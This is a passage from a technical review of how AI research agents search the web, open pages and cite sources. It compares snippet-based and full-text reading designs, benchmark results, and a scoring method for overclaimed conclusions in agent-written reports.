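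Gemini Deep Research's open rate is unknown because no log is available. This is a large gap in the evidence, since Gemini's reports on ResearcherBench drew on an average of 39 documents each, more than any other system's. Rao and colleagues had a similar problem in their study of invented web addresses. They found that OpenAI's deep research agent cited fewer addresses that appeared never to have existed than Google's did, and suggested that OpenAI's agent might be able to cite only pages it had visited. They could not check this without access to the system's internals.

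### Larger studies of search logs

Three larger studies measure something else. They count the pages that a model's searches listed, whether or not the model opened them.

Strauss and colleagues analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, taken from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' responses to the same query. The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. The researchers count a page as "visited" if the model's search log lists it, and they use "consume", "read" and "search" interchangeably. By this definition, the median Sonar answer had ten visited pages and five cited ones, but Sonar may have received anything from a few lines to the full text of each visited page.

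Their main measure is the attribution gap, the number of pages listed in the log minus the number cited. It measures how many sources go without credit, which matters to publishers, but it has little to do with how often an agent opens the pages it cites. If a model's search lists ten pages and the model cites all ten without opening any, its attribution gap and its open rate are both zero, which is the best possible gap but the worst possible open rate.

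Strauss and colleagues also found that 7% of the links cited by the GPT-4o models were missing from those models' search logs. They suggest that OpenAI may have trimmed the logs too strictly before returning them, or that the models may have cited addresses from their training data. They think trimming is likely because GPT-4o's logs list hardly any pages that its answers don't cite. The median answer had two pages in the log and two citations.

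If a trimmed log omits a page that the agent opened, an auditor will count the page as unopened. If the log keeps mainly the pages that the agent cited, nearly every citation will have a matching entry, and an auditor who treats entries as visits will conclude that the agent visited almost everything it cited. Strauss and colleagues dropped the unmatched citations before calculating the attribution gap, so their results for GPT-4o depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

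Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected a larger sample of ordinary use for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They asked 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to request their data from the companies and donate it. This produced 171,264 conversations with about 845,000 turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and the model's reply. Only about 49,000 of those turns involved web search, and more than 42,000 of these came from ChatGPT.

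Nearly all the URLs that the models cited were among their search results. The share was 94.7% for ChatGPT, 95.4% for Claude, 99.6% for Grok and 100% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure could not have been lower, because its export format attaches citations only to search results.

The study doesn't separate search results that the model opened from those it only saw in a list. Amani and colleagues recovered from the exports prompts, replies, search calls, queries, the addresses of search results, and citations, where the platform disclosed them, but no record of page openings. Their figures show that a model could have used search results to find almost every page it cited, but not whether it opened those pages. So "95% of citations come from search results" doesn't mean that 95% of citations are snippet citations.

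Amani and colleagues attribute the other 5% or so of ChatGPT's citations to the model's training, although they acknowledge that this is approximate. Some may instead be pages the model reached through a link on a page it had opened or an address in the user's message, since neither would necessarily appear in the search results. The researchers tested these 8,930 addresses and found that 89% worked and only about 1% appeared never to have existed. These figures fit either explanation, because Wikipedia dominates the group and a model can easily reproduce its addresses from training.

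They also tested whether the pages supported the models' claims. Depending on the platform or model, the citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer didn't cite. The researchers downloaded the pages themselves, so the supporting sentence may have been in a part of the page that the model never received, and the model may have written the claim from memory.

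Jiang and colleagues recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it answers. They ran 80 questions twenty times each with the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, and the average answer had about 23 main candidate pages and between six and seven citations. With GPT-5.4 Thinking and a smaller set of questions, answers had about 74 candidates and eight citations. A candidate is a page that the search returned, so these are again counts of listed pages. The citation counts include pages that ChatGPT attached to a cited source as further support, even when the user doesn't see them as separate links.

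Even these recordings were incomplete. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the search queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 runs. An auditor can exclude those runs because the gap is known. The kind of trimming that Strauss and colleagues suspect is harder to handle, because nothing in the log marks where an entry was removed.

### Do opened pages support their claims better?

Singha Roy and colleagues' audit appears to be the only one, at least among research preprints, that checks cited links against the pages the agent opened. There also appears to be no published comparison of how well opened and unopened citations support their claims. The audit's smoothing scores don't provide one because they measure each conclusion against evidence from all the documents a report cites, whether or not the agent opened them.

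The largest studies of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them don't use tool logs. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 1.27 million citations from ten models and tried to download every cited page to check it against the claim. The downloads succeeded for 58% of the distinct URLs. Downloads from forums and question-and-answer sites failed most often, because those sites block automated visitors. This method can't show whether a model opened the pages it cited.

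*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines three open systems in which several agents share the work, and traces unsupported statements and wrong citations to the agent that introduced them. The evaluation uses 20 research tasks and about 200 sentences for each agent. It measures how often each agent makes a mistake, but not whether the system opened the pages it cited.

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. Selvam and Ghosh kept full logs of a GPT-5.4 agent that answered the same 100 hard questions three times, each time with a different company's search tool. The agent could open any page in the results, and it tried to open an average of 1.0 to 1.3 pages per question. Of the 6,869 usable records of pages listed in the search results, 350 (about 5%) included text from an opened page. The study doesn't match opened pages to citations,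 so it doesn't show what share of the cited pages the agent opened.

Selvam and Ghosh also had another model judge when the agent first saw enough evidence for the correct answer. The search results alone were sufficient for 30 of the 100 questions with Brave's search tool, and for 16 each with Tavily's and Firecrawl's. Opening pages supplied the evidence for only three more questions with Brave, eight with Tavily and three with Firecrawl. These counts may understate how much opening pages can add, because the agent opened very few, and those it left closed may have contained the answers to many of the other questions.

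The agent also rarely opened pages whose search results already contained the answer. Across all three tools, there were 62 cases with at least one such result, and the agent opened one of those pages in only nine of them. The pages it did open were usually ones whose search results didn't contain the answer.

If research agents choose pages in the same way, comparing opened and unopened citations directly would be misleading. Agents would open pages mostly for difficult claims, and many of the unopened citations would be for easy claims that the snippet had already settled. The unopened citations might then support their claims better overall, even if opening a page improved every claim it was used for. A fairer test would randomly choose which cited pages the agent must open before finishing its report, then compare how well those pages and the remaining ones support their claims.

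## How search tools decide what the agent reads

A search tool selects pages, ranks them and shows the agent a snippet of each. The agent then chooses which of those pages to open. If it opens none, the snippets are all it learns during the run about the pages it cites.

### How a snippet is made

Search companies publish little about how they choose snippets, but Sieve, the system in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, is open. The agent writes a query that can contain operators such as AND and NOT. Sieve drops the operators and any terms the agent wanted to exclude, then scores passages of the page by how much their words overlap with the remaining terms. It cuts the highest-scoring passage to 25 words and uses that as the snippet.

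Suppose an agent searches for the invented iron trial with the query "iron tablets reduce fatigue". The sentence "After twelve weeks, participants who took iron reported less fatigue than those who took the placebo" shares two words with the query. The paragraph on patient groups might include the sentence "Among the 280 participants with normal ferritin, scores did not differ between the two arms." Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, so this sentence is directly relevant to the question, but it shares no words with the query. Under Sieve's rule, the agent would see the first sentence.

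Snippets from Google and other general search engines don't always come from the text that visitors see. Some are descriptions that the publisher wrote for search engines. Publishers can also limit what Google shows by forbidding snippets for a page, setting a maximum length, or marking parts of the page that a snippet may not use. These limits presumably apply to an agent whose search tool gets its results from Google, so a very short snippet may reflect the publisher's settings and not how much the page contains.

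### Why the matching passage tends to agree with the question

Counting shared words doesn't measure whether a passage agrees with the query. "Iron did not reduce fatigue" scores as high as "Iron reduced fatigue", so a snippet can contradict what the agent expected. The bias comes from how people and models write queries and how authors write pages.

An agent usually puts the answer it expects into the query, and a page's main finding tends to use the same words. Exceptions to the finding use words the agent had no reason to search for, such as "ferritin", "subgroup" or "baseline". Exceptions also tend to come after the finding, so even when both are in the same passage, the snippet's length limit is more likely to cut the exception. A query about iron and normal ferritin would probably return the passage with the exception, but the agent would have to suspect that ferritin matters before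 writing that query.

Some search tools compare meanings instead of words, which would help with ferritin. But they still look for the passage closest to the question, and for "Does iron reduce fatigue?" that is likely to be the one that answers it in a sentence. We can infer the direction of the error from how these tools select passages, but not how often it happens.

### How much text a result contains

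The amount of text per result varies widely, from Sieve's 25 words and Luna's median of 585 characters in the audit by Singha Roy and colleagues to the 10,000 characters that the search tool in *CITECHOICE* could return. With five results per search, the *CITECHOICE* tool could give the model 50,000 characters at once, or about 8,000 words. Five snippets of Luna's median length would total fewer than 3,000 characters.

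Returning the full text of every search result would keep an agent from citing pages it has seen only as snippets, but it can also lower the agent's accuracy. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* compared a version in which the agent automatically received the full text of every result with one in which it received short results and chose which pages to open. Both used the same keyword ranking and returned at most five results per search. On the hardest of the three collections, the agent answered 13.6% of questions correctly when it received everything and 34.7% when it chose, although the automatic version took in about twice as much text. On the easiest collection, the two were nearly equal, at 42.4% and 43.7%.

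This is probably because irrelevant text makes it harder for the model to find and use the relevant part. The agent was a 30-billion-parameter model, and larger models may cope better. The questions had short answers, so the test can't show how whole pages would affect the accuracy of citations in a long report. Still, the result means that tool designers can have a good reason besides cost to keep results short.

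### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools return and charge

According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can set the amount of search text the model receives before it answers to low, medium or high, none of which corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. By default, the tool also caps the total text it returns over a whole run. OpenAI suggests removing the cap for research that has to inspect many pages and might otherwise stop at the limit. Developers can also restrict the tool to stored copies of pages, in which case the model may read an older version than the one a reader finds by clicking the link.

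With this tool, only reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, can open pages and search within them. Other models apparently receive only the search results. If so, their citations can't come from pages they opened, however careful their instructions are.

OpenAI mentions a call fee for searches but not for the other two actions, although the text of an opened page still uses tokens. In September 2025, Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches, regardless of how many results each one returned. The results also counted as input tokens, while the model was answering and in every later turn of the conversation.

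Long search results are expensive. At roughly four characters to a token, 50,000 characters of results come to about 12,500 tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the model's first pass over that text would cost nearly four cents, several times the fee for the search itself. Five snippets of 585 characters would cost about a fifth of a cent. Whoever pays for the tokens therefore has a financial reason to prefer short results and an agent that opens few pages.

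OpenAI cites a page by adding an annotation to the answer with the page's address, its title, and the position in the answer where the citation belongs. A developer can tell from this which sentence the link goes with, but not which passage of the page the sentence came from. Anthropic's citations include up to 150 characters of the source, which readers can compare with the claim if they are shown the excerpt. Anthropic attaches citations to separate blocks of the answer, so in its sample response the opening words "Based on the search results" have none.

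Both companies require developers to make the links visible and clickable when they display an answer. These rules help readers reach the cited pages, but an application can follow them without disclosing whether the model opened those pages. OpenAI also offers a list of sources, which it describes both as all the addresses "retrieved" during a search and as those the model "consulted". An address may count as retrieved just because it appeared in the search results, so the list may include pages the model never opened.

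### Designs for reading a page

Research agents mostly use one of four designs to retrieve the text of a page. The designs differ in what the agent doesn't see and in what an auditor can determine afterwards.

| Design | What the agent never sees | What the log can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Everything on the page outside the snippet | Which snippets the model received, and that it opened nothing |
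| Open a page and receive an extract or summary | Whatever the extraction step left out | That the tool visited the page, what it looked for and what it passed on |
| Open a page and search within it | Lines outside the part on display and the matches it found | Which lines the model received |
| Store pages and query them later | Stored lines that it neither read nor matched | Which pages it stored and which lines it received |

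The entries in the last column assume that the log keeps the full text each tool returned. A log that records only action names and addresses proves much less.

**Extracts and summaries.** In the second design, the agent supplies an address and a goal, such as "find out whether iron tablets reduce fatigue". Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking*, describe how their agent, NestBrowse, turns this into a goal-conditioned extract. The software divides the page into segments P₁ to Pₙ and starts with an empty set of notes, W. For each segment in turn, a model picks out what is relevant to the goal g and adds it to the notes:

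W ← W ∪ f(Pᵢ, g)

Here f(Pᵢ, g) is the material the model extracts from segment Pᵢ. After the model processes the last segment, the software gives the agent W and discards the rest.

Tools use extraction because pages can be very long. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, a single page can easily exceed 64,000 tokens and may even pass a million, while the models they consider can typically hold 128,000 or 256,000 tokens in total. The usual alternative, cutting off the end of the page, loses whatever was there. With extraction, text from any part of the page can at least reach the agent.

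The extraction step also has the same weakness as snippets, because the agent sets the goal before it has seen the page. If the notes contain no passage about ferritin, the agent can't tell whether the page lacked one or the extraction step missed it.

NestBrowse's training does little to prevent this. Li, Wu and colleagues trained it on example runs that followed the format, used the tools correctly and reached the right final answer. They didn't otherwise check the intermediate steps, so an extract that dropped an important qualification could become a training example if the final answer was still right.

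The log records the extract the agent received, but an auditor also needs the page as it was at the time to judge whether the extract was fair. If the log doesn't include a copy of the page, the auditor has to download the page again and hope that it hasn't changed.

**Finding text within an open page.** In the third design, which has no extraction step, the agent opens a page, sees a limited number of numbered lines, and can search the page for a word. In *OpenResearcher*, Li and colleagues give their agent a search tool that looks for exact matches. A search for "side effects" would miss a paragraph that says "adverse events" instead, so a failed search is weak evidence that a page doesn't discuss something.

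The log of this design is easier to interpret because the page's lines are numbered, so an auditor can see exactly which part of the page the model received. If the model cites the iron trial for a claim about all adults and the log shows it received lines 1 to 80, the auditor can check whether the paragraph on patient groups comes after line 80.

**Storing pages.** *Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the fourth design. The agent saves a page as a text file and gets back only the file's location, its length and whether it had already saved the page. To see any of the text, it has to search the stored files or read a range of lines. A search returns up to 20 matches with a few lines around each, and a reading returns at most 200 lines. The agent can come back to a stored page many steps later with a different question, without downloading it again.

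With this design, fetching a page puts none of its text into the agent's context. An auditor who counts each fetch as an opened page could therefore give a perfect open rate to an agent that has read none of the text. The auditor has to count the pages from which the agent later read or matched some text.

The stored files could still make an excellent record. Each begins with the page's address, the time of retrieval and the length of the text. Together with the log, the files would show what the page contained and which lines the model received. None of the other designs shows both by default. Liu and colleagues describe the store as something an auditor can examine after the run, but their software deletes it when the run ends, so anyone who wants to examine it has to make a copy first.

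*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes an older design based on quotation. The model browsed the web through text commands. To use a page as evidence, it had to select a passage from the page it was viewing with a quote command, and the software saved the passage with the page's title and site. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages.

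Each of WebGPT's references therefore came with a passage that a reader could compare with the claim, and the model chose that passage while looking at the page. It could still quote the main result of the iron trial and miss the paragraph about patient groups. But it had to read at least part of a page before citing it, which many current agents no longer have to do. The 150 characters in Anthropic's citations look similar, but they can come from a search result as well as from an opened page.

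### How much the design matters

Liu and colleagues compared these designs using the same search service, the same basic instructions and three different models. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set in which each answer is one hard-to-find fact. They tested two versions of the design with extracts, one that returned a relevant part of the page and one that returned a summary by another model. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

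| Design | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, receive part of the page | 30.5% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Open, receive a summary | 37.5% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Open and search within the page | 42.0% | 50.5% | 66.0% |
| Store pages and query them later | 44.5% | 52.5% | 70.5% |

The order is the same for all three models, which is some evidence that it isn't due to chance. But storing pages beat searching within an open page by only 2 to 4.5 percentage points, or four to nine questions out of 200, and each figure is the best of three runs. On WideSearch, a set of tasks in which the agent fills in large tables, storing pages did about as well as receiving summaries. The evidence for letting an agent search a page's own text is stronger than the evidence for storing that text.

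The design also changed how often agents searched. Agents that couldn't open pages made 70 to 101 searches per BrowseComp question, compared with 58 to 81 for agents that could. An agent that can't open a page apparently runs another search instead. A high number of searches may therefore be the result of poor reading tools, so it is a bad measure of how thorough the research was.

Agents with stored pages went back to them more often. On BrowseComp, they returned to 12% to 20% of pages after turning to another one, compared with 3% to 10% in the other designs. On WideSearch, they returned to 67% to 76%, compared with less than 9%. The design itself may explain some of this gap, because an agent that stores several pages before reading any has to go back to the first one to read it at all. Still, an agent needs to return to a page when a later source casts doubt on it.

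Liu and colleagues also argue that the agent benefits from searching all its stored pages at once. When they restricted searches to one page at a time, the smallest model's accuracy on BrowseComp fell by five points, or 10 of 200 questions. But without the restriction, that model had searched all its pages at once on only 15 questions, so the restriction would have had to cause wrong answers on two thirds of those to account for the whole drop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may come from steps the agent wasted on searches that the software refused, and chance variation between runs could also explain some of it.

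### How presentation changes what an agent opens and cites

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* reports that removing Sieve's 25-word snippets lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points, a statistically significant drop on all three collections. The agent made more model calls without the snippets, but these didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

The agent can tell from a heading such as "Results" what kind of text a section contains, but not whether that text is relevant to the question. The snippet gives the agent a sample of it. In this experiment the agent could still fetch the section after seeing the snippet, so the result supports using snippets to choose what to read, but not citing them in place of the full text.

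*CITECHOICE* examines a later step, in which the agent already has long passages from several pages and decides which pages to cite. A GPT-5.4 agent answered 129 everyday questions with live searches, and the researchers saved everything it received. They then looked for pairs of pages that came from the same search and contained evidence for the same fact, so either page would have been a correct citation. To avoid favoring their hypothesis, they chose the pairs without looking at the pages' ranks or at which pages the agent had cited.

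For each of 113 such pairs, the researchers chose one page at random as the target and had a model rewrite it both as continuous prose and as structured text with headings and lists or a table. Both versions had to contain the same facts and caveats at about the same length. The researchers also swapped the positions of the two pages in the search results, which gave four combinations per pair and 452 in all. For each combination, they restored the saved conversation with only those changes and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the changes.

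The target page gained 0.50 citations per answer when its text was structured rather than written as prose (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), after the researchers averaged the results for questions about the same underlying fact. The total number of citations in the answer didn't increase, and the other page of the pair lost almost no citations. In one pair of pages explaining the rule that a passport must be valid for six months, the target received no citations as prose but three or four as structured text.

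The evidence that structure helps a page get cited at all is less clear. The share of answers that cited the target at least once rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a 1.4-point drop to a 10.4-point rise. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so the effect may not be due to headings and lists alone. When the researchers kept the exact words and changed only the layout, the results were too unstable to show whether layout alone helps.

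A page's position in the results had only a small effect on whether the agent cited it. In the original answers, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. But search engines put better pages higher, so this 42-point gap reflects quality as well as position. Moving the same page above or below its competitor changed its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points, and made no difference in a separate set of cases held back for confirmation.

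This result may not carry over to agents that work from short snippets. The agent in *CITECHOICE* had up to 10,000 characters from every page, so it could judge a page ranked fifth nearly as well as one ranked first. An agent with 585 characters per page has less text to judge by and may rely more on the order of the list, especially when choosing which pages to open. The experiment couldn't test this because it kept the searches fixed and had no separate step for opening pages.

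The researchers also generated some answers a second time from the same conversation, and in 15% of cases the target went from cited to uncited or the other way round. Similarly, if an agent in a log audit writes two reports from the same searches and opened pages, the reports may cite different pages and so have different open rates. An audit with one report per question, like that of Singha Roy and colleagues, includes some of this variation, which matters most for the sets with only 17 or 18 questions.

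## When a snippet is enough and what it leaves out

An agent that sees only snippets can answer many hard questions, as long as each has one short answer. Writing a report from snippets is riskier, because its conclusions often depend on conditions that appear elsewhere on the page.

### Questions with one short answer

Liu and colleagues tested agents that could search but not open pages. On 200 BrowseComp questions, these agents answered 27.5% correctly with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 37.5% with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 62.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding a tool that opens a page and returns the part most relevant to a stated goal raised these scores by only 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

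The table shows the scores with snippets only and the points each reading design added. The WideSearch figures measure how well the agent filled in whole rows of a table, out of 100, with penalties for both missing and wrong rows.

| Design | BrowseComp, Qwen 35B | BrowseComp, Qwen 122B | BrowseComp, DeepSeek | WideSearch, Qwen 35B | WideSearch, Qwen 122B | WideSearch, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
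| Snippets only | 27.5 | 37.5 | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 42.5 |
| Open, receive part of the page | +3.0 | +6.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.5 | +3.4 |
| Open, receive a summary | +10.0 | +10.5 | +2.0 | +12.4 | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| Open and search within the page | +14.5 | +13.0 | +4.0 | +10.2 | +9.3 | +4.6 |
| Store pages and query them later | +17.0 | +15.0 | +8.5 | +11.2 | +12.4 | +8.9 |

The smallest gains on BrowseComp could easily be due to chance. Both agents in each comparison answered the same 200 questions, so the gap depends only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Liu and colleagues don't report how many there were, but suppose there were 40. If the tool made no difference, each of the 40 would be a coin toss, and the gap would have a standard deviation of

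√40 / 200 ≈ 3.2 percentage points

Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction in about 43% of comparisons, and a gap of at least 6 points in about 8%. With 60 such questions instead of 40, chance would produce a gap of at least 6 points in about 15%. DeepSeek's gain of 1.5 points is only three questions. All three gaps favour the tool, so it probably helps, but not by much. Reporting the best of three runs also raises all the scores and favours designs whose results vary more from run to run.

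The largest gains are much less likely to be due to chance. Agents that stored pages correctly answered 34 more questions than agents with only snippets when using the smallest model, 30 more with the middle one and 17 more with DeepSeek. By the same calculation, even a gap of 17 questions would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. What the tool returns matters more than whether the agent can open pages. With the smallest model, receiving part of a page added six correct answers, and storing whole pages added another 28.

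Some of the answers in the snippet-only test may have come from the model's memory. BrowseComp's clues are fixed facts about the past, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that a model that knows enough can answer such questions without searching. On the 800 questions in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which rest on recent facts, frontier models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. Liu and colleagues' comparison has no version without search, so it's unclear how much of DeepSeek's 62.0% came from snippets. Memory alone probably explains little of the smaller models' scores, because in *CORE* a 30-billion-parameter model without tools answered 4.6% of a set of BrowseComp questions. But a model can also guess an answer from memory and then find a snippet that confirms it.

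The WideSearch tables were hard with every design, so Liu and colleagues overstate the difference between WideSearch and BrowseComp when they call the tables "essentially unsolvable from snippets". With snippets only, the three models reached 65%, 68% and 83% of their best WideSearch scores, and 62%, 71% and 88% of their best BrowseComp scores. The scores for individual table cells are more informative. Agents with snippets reached 82% to 93% of the cell scores that the same models achieved with stored pages. Snippets often supplied a single fact but were less reliable for completing a whole row.

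### Finding the right page and the right passage

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, separated finding a document from reading enough of it. They took 830 BrowseComp questions, built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and had people mark which ones contained evidence and which contained the final answer. Their search tool returned five results at a time, each cut to the document's first 512 tokens (roughly 2,000 characters), which is about one-sixteenth the length of the average document.

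For 86.5% of the questions, those first 512 tokens included the answer in at least one of the marked documents. This is encouraging for agents that read little, but it doesn't mean a typical snippet would contain the answer that often. A 512-token passage is about three and a half times as long as Luna's median snippet. Each question also has an average of 2.9 documents with the answer, and a question counts towards the 86.5% if just one of them has it in its first 512 tokens. The agent may also need clues from other documents to recognise the answer, and these can be further down the page.

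Chen and colleagues then gave two models a tool for reading whole documents. GPT-4.1 read an average of 1.85 full documents per question, and its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, a gain of 68 questions, too large to plausibly be due to chance. Qwen3-32B improved from 10.4% to 11.7%, a gain of 11 questions, which could be due to chance. It used the tool only about once every four questions, so the test provides little evidence about how much it would have gained from reading more.

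GPT-4.1's bigger problem was finding the right documents. When the researchers gave it all the documents marked as evidence, it answered 93.5% of the questions. Replacing a simple keyword search with a stronger search method raised its score from 14.6% to 35.4%, though it still saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. This gain was about two and a half times the gain from the tool for reading whole documents.

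The study also measured which documents the agents cited when they could read only these openings. With the stronger search method, an average of 91.8% of the documents OpenAI's o3 cited were documents people had marked as evidence for the question. The figure was 83.4% for GPT-5, 58.5% for GPT-4.1 and 20.0% for Qwen3-32B. A capable model can therefore choose relevant sources without reading them in full. But the measure doesn't check whether each document supports the sentence that cites it.

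*CORE* tests whether an agent does better with less text when the search tool chooses that text well. It divides documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens and picks 300 candidates for each query. A second model then compares the query with each passage token by token, selects up to ten passages, and picks the best short segment from each. The score of a segment is

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

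Here hᵢ and vⱼ are lists of numbers that represent a token of the query and a token of the segment, and their product is larger when the two tokens are more similar in meaning and context. For each query token, the tool finds the closest match in the segment, then adds up the scores of these matches. The agent receives only the highest-scoring segment, which is usually about 100 tokens long.

On the 830 questions of *BrowseComp-Plus*, a 30-billion-parameter research model answered 62.6% correctly when the tool returned passages ranked by the first stage alone, and 70.8% with the second stage and the short segments. *CORE* attributes this gain entirely to more relevant and compact snippets. But the second stage also changes which passages the model sees, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from shortening them.

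The score rose again, to 80.1%, when the agent could ask for the text around a snippet and the tool stopped repeating snippets it had already shown. The researchers added both features at once, so the contribution of each is unknown. Still, the best version gave the agent a way to read beyond the snippets.

*CORE* also compares its tools with those of two other open research agents. With GPT-5.4, the agent answered 84.7% of the questions using Tongyi DeepResearch's tools, which returned about 26,300 tokens per search, and 94.9% using CORE's tools, which returned about 3,400. The tools also differ in how they let the agent read documents, so length isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. The agent answered 91.5% using OpenResearcher's tools, which also return short results. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it answered only two more of the 830 questions using CORE's tools than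 using OpenResearcher's.

In one of CORE's logs, a snippet was enough to choose the right document but left out the answer. The agent had to find which room an author credited with getting her to start a bestselling book. After several searches, it suspected the author was Betty Friedan and found a snippet from a history of the New York Public Library. The snippet quoted her as saying she wouldn't have started the book without the library, but it broke off before naming the room. The agent asked for more of the document and found the name, the Frederick Lewis Allen Room, in the text that followed.

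### How the smoothing score works

The tests above grade a short answer, or the cells and rows of a table, against a reference, so an agent can score full marks without knowing whether its source attached any conditions to the claim. In a report on iron tablets, the user may need those conditions most.

Singha Roy and colleagues designed their smoothing score to detect this kind of overclaiming in a report's main conclusions. The procedure has five steps:

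1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges or conditions that appear beside them.
2. For each conclusion, the model goes through every document the report cites, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. It identifies the main topics in the documents that bear on the conclusion.
4. It sorts the evidence by topic, so that conflicting findings on the same point appear together.
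5. A stronger model, GPT-5, reads the conclusion and the sorted evidence and decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful.

A conclusion scores 1 if it needs no change and 2 if it needs only an added caveat. It scores 3 if its main point holds but its scope, comparison or level of confidence has to change. It scores 4 if it has to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and 5 if it has to be replaced. The researchers treat conclusions that score 3 or above as materially misleading.

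The judge isn't supposed to count the pieces of evidence on each side. In one worked example, a report predicted that a method for training reasoning models would become mainstream. The model found 61 supporting findings and 77 opposing ones, but the claim scored 2. Most of the opposing findings showed that the method has limits or that alternatives also work, which doesn't rule out the method becoming mainstream.

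Every system had a substantial share of misleading conclusions, with at least 22% of its claims scoring 3 or higher across the four question sets. On ResearcherBench, average scores ranged from 1.93 for Sol to 3.27 for Gemini Deep Research.

To validate GPT-5 as the judge, two of the researchers scored 73 claims with the same rubric, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher on 56% and was within one point on 93%. The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Its table lists 0.71 for the two researchers and 0.68 for GPT-5 and the first researcher, but the text beside the table lists 0.64 and 0.62. With either set of figures, GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher nearly as well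 as the second researcher did.

The validation also gives reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. The first researcher gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. The average gap between Luna and DR Tulu was 0.89 points in GPT-5's scores but 0.20 in the researcher's. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the researcher's score on only 19% of claims. But all the judges ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order, so the score is better for comparing reports than for estimating how many claims are misleading.

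### Giving agents the full documents

Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether more text would reduce smoothing. For 61 ResearcherBench questions, they collected the full text of the documents that Luna and Sonnet 5 had cited in their original reports. They turned off web search, gave each model its own set of documents, and asked for a new report.

They also tested a set of instructions, with and without the documents. The instructions told the model to state the conditions under which a result was shown, point out disagreements between sources, and avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion. The model also had to avoid conclusive language unless the sources warranted it, and say when they didn't support a conclusion.

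The table shows the average smoothing score, the share of claims that scored 3 or higher, and the length of the reports relative to the originals.

| Condition | Luna, score | Luna, 3 or higher | Luna, length | Sonnet 5, score | Sonnet 5, 3 or higher | Sonnet 5, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.95 | 29% | 1.0× | 2.54 | 61% | 1.0× |
| Web search and instructions | 1.88 | 26% | 1.0× | 2.23 | 44% | 1.1× |
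| Full documents | 1.80 | 23% | 1.6× | 2.38 | 51% | 1.2× |
| Full documents and instructions | 1.52 | 12% | 1.4× | 1.78 | 25% | 1.3× |

The documents and the instructions worked much better together than separately. For Luna, the instructions alone lowered the score by 0.07 and the documents alone by 0.15, but both together lowered it by 0.43. For Sonnet 5, the reductions were 0.31, 0.16 and 0.76.

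One example is about how a system that keeps learning can preserve what it already knows. In the original report, the model wrote that protection "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The judge gave this a 4 because some of the cited documents supported freezing parts of the system. When given the documents and the instructions, the model wrote that useful parts "should be protected from destructive updates" and listed both frozen and soft methods as options, which scored 1.

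The second version fits the evidence better, but it leaves open the choice between the two methods, while the first recommended one of them. Leaving it open is right if the evidence is mixed. But the smoothing score doesn't measure how useful a conclusion is, so a model would also score well for being vague when the evidence did favour one method.

A question comparing LIMO and s1, two papers on training reasoning models, shows more directly what the full documents can add. Working from web search, Luna wrote that LIMO appeared stronger across a broad range of benchmarks. That answer scored 4. With the full documents, Luna reported LIMO's higher scores but added that the two studies had evaluated their models differently, so the numbers didn't establish which was better. This answer scored 1, even without the instructions. A search snippet could easily include the benchmark results but leave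 out how the models were evaluated. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

### Does a lack of reading cause overclaiming?

Giving agents the full text of their sources removed only a small part of the overclaiming in this experiment, which suggests that not reading sources isn't the main cause. The documents alone closed about 16% of the gap between Luna's original score and a perfect score of 1, and about 10% of the gap for Sonnet 5. Even with the instructions added, just over half of the gap remained for both models.

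Models also overclaim when summarising a text they are given. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a study by Peters and Chin-Yee that tested ten models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise.

Still, a model given a document may not use all of it. The documents cited in a typical ResearcherBench report total about 78,000 words for Luna and about 155,000 for Sonnet 5, so the model could easily miss a paragraph that limits a finding. Luna is the cleaner test because Sonnet 5's encrypted search results may already have contained much of this text.

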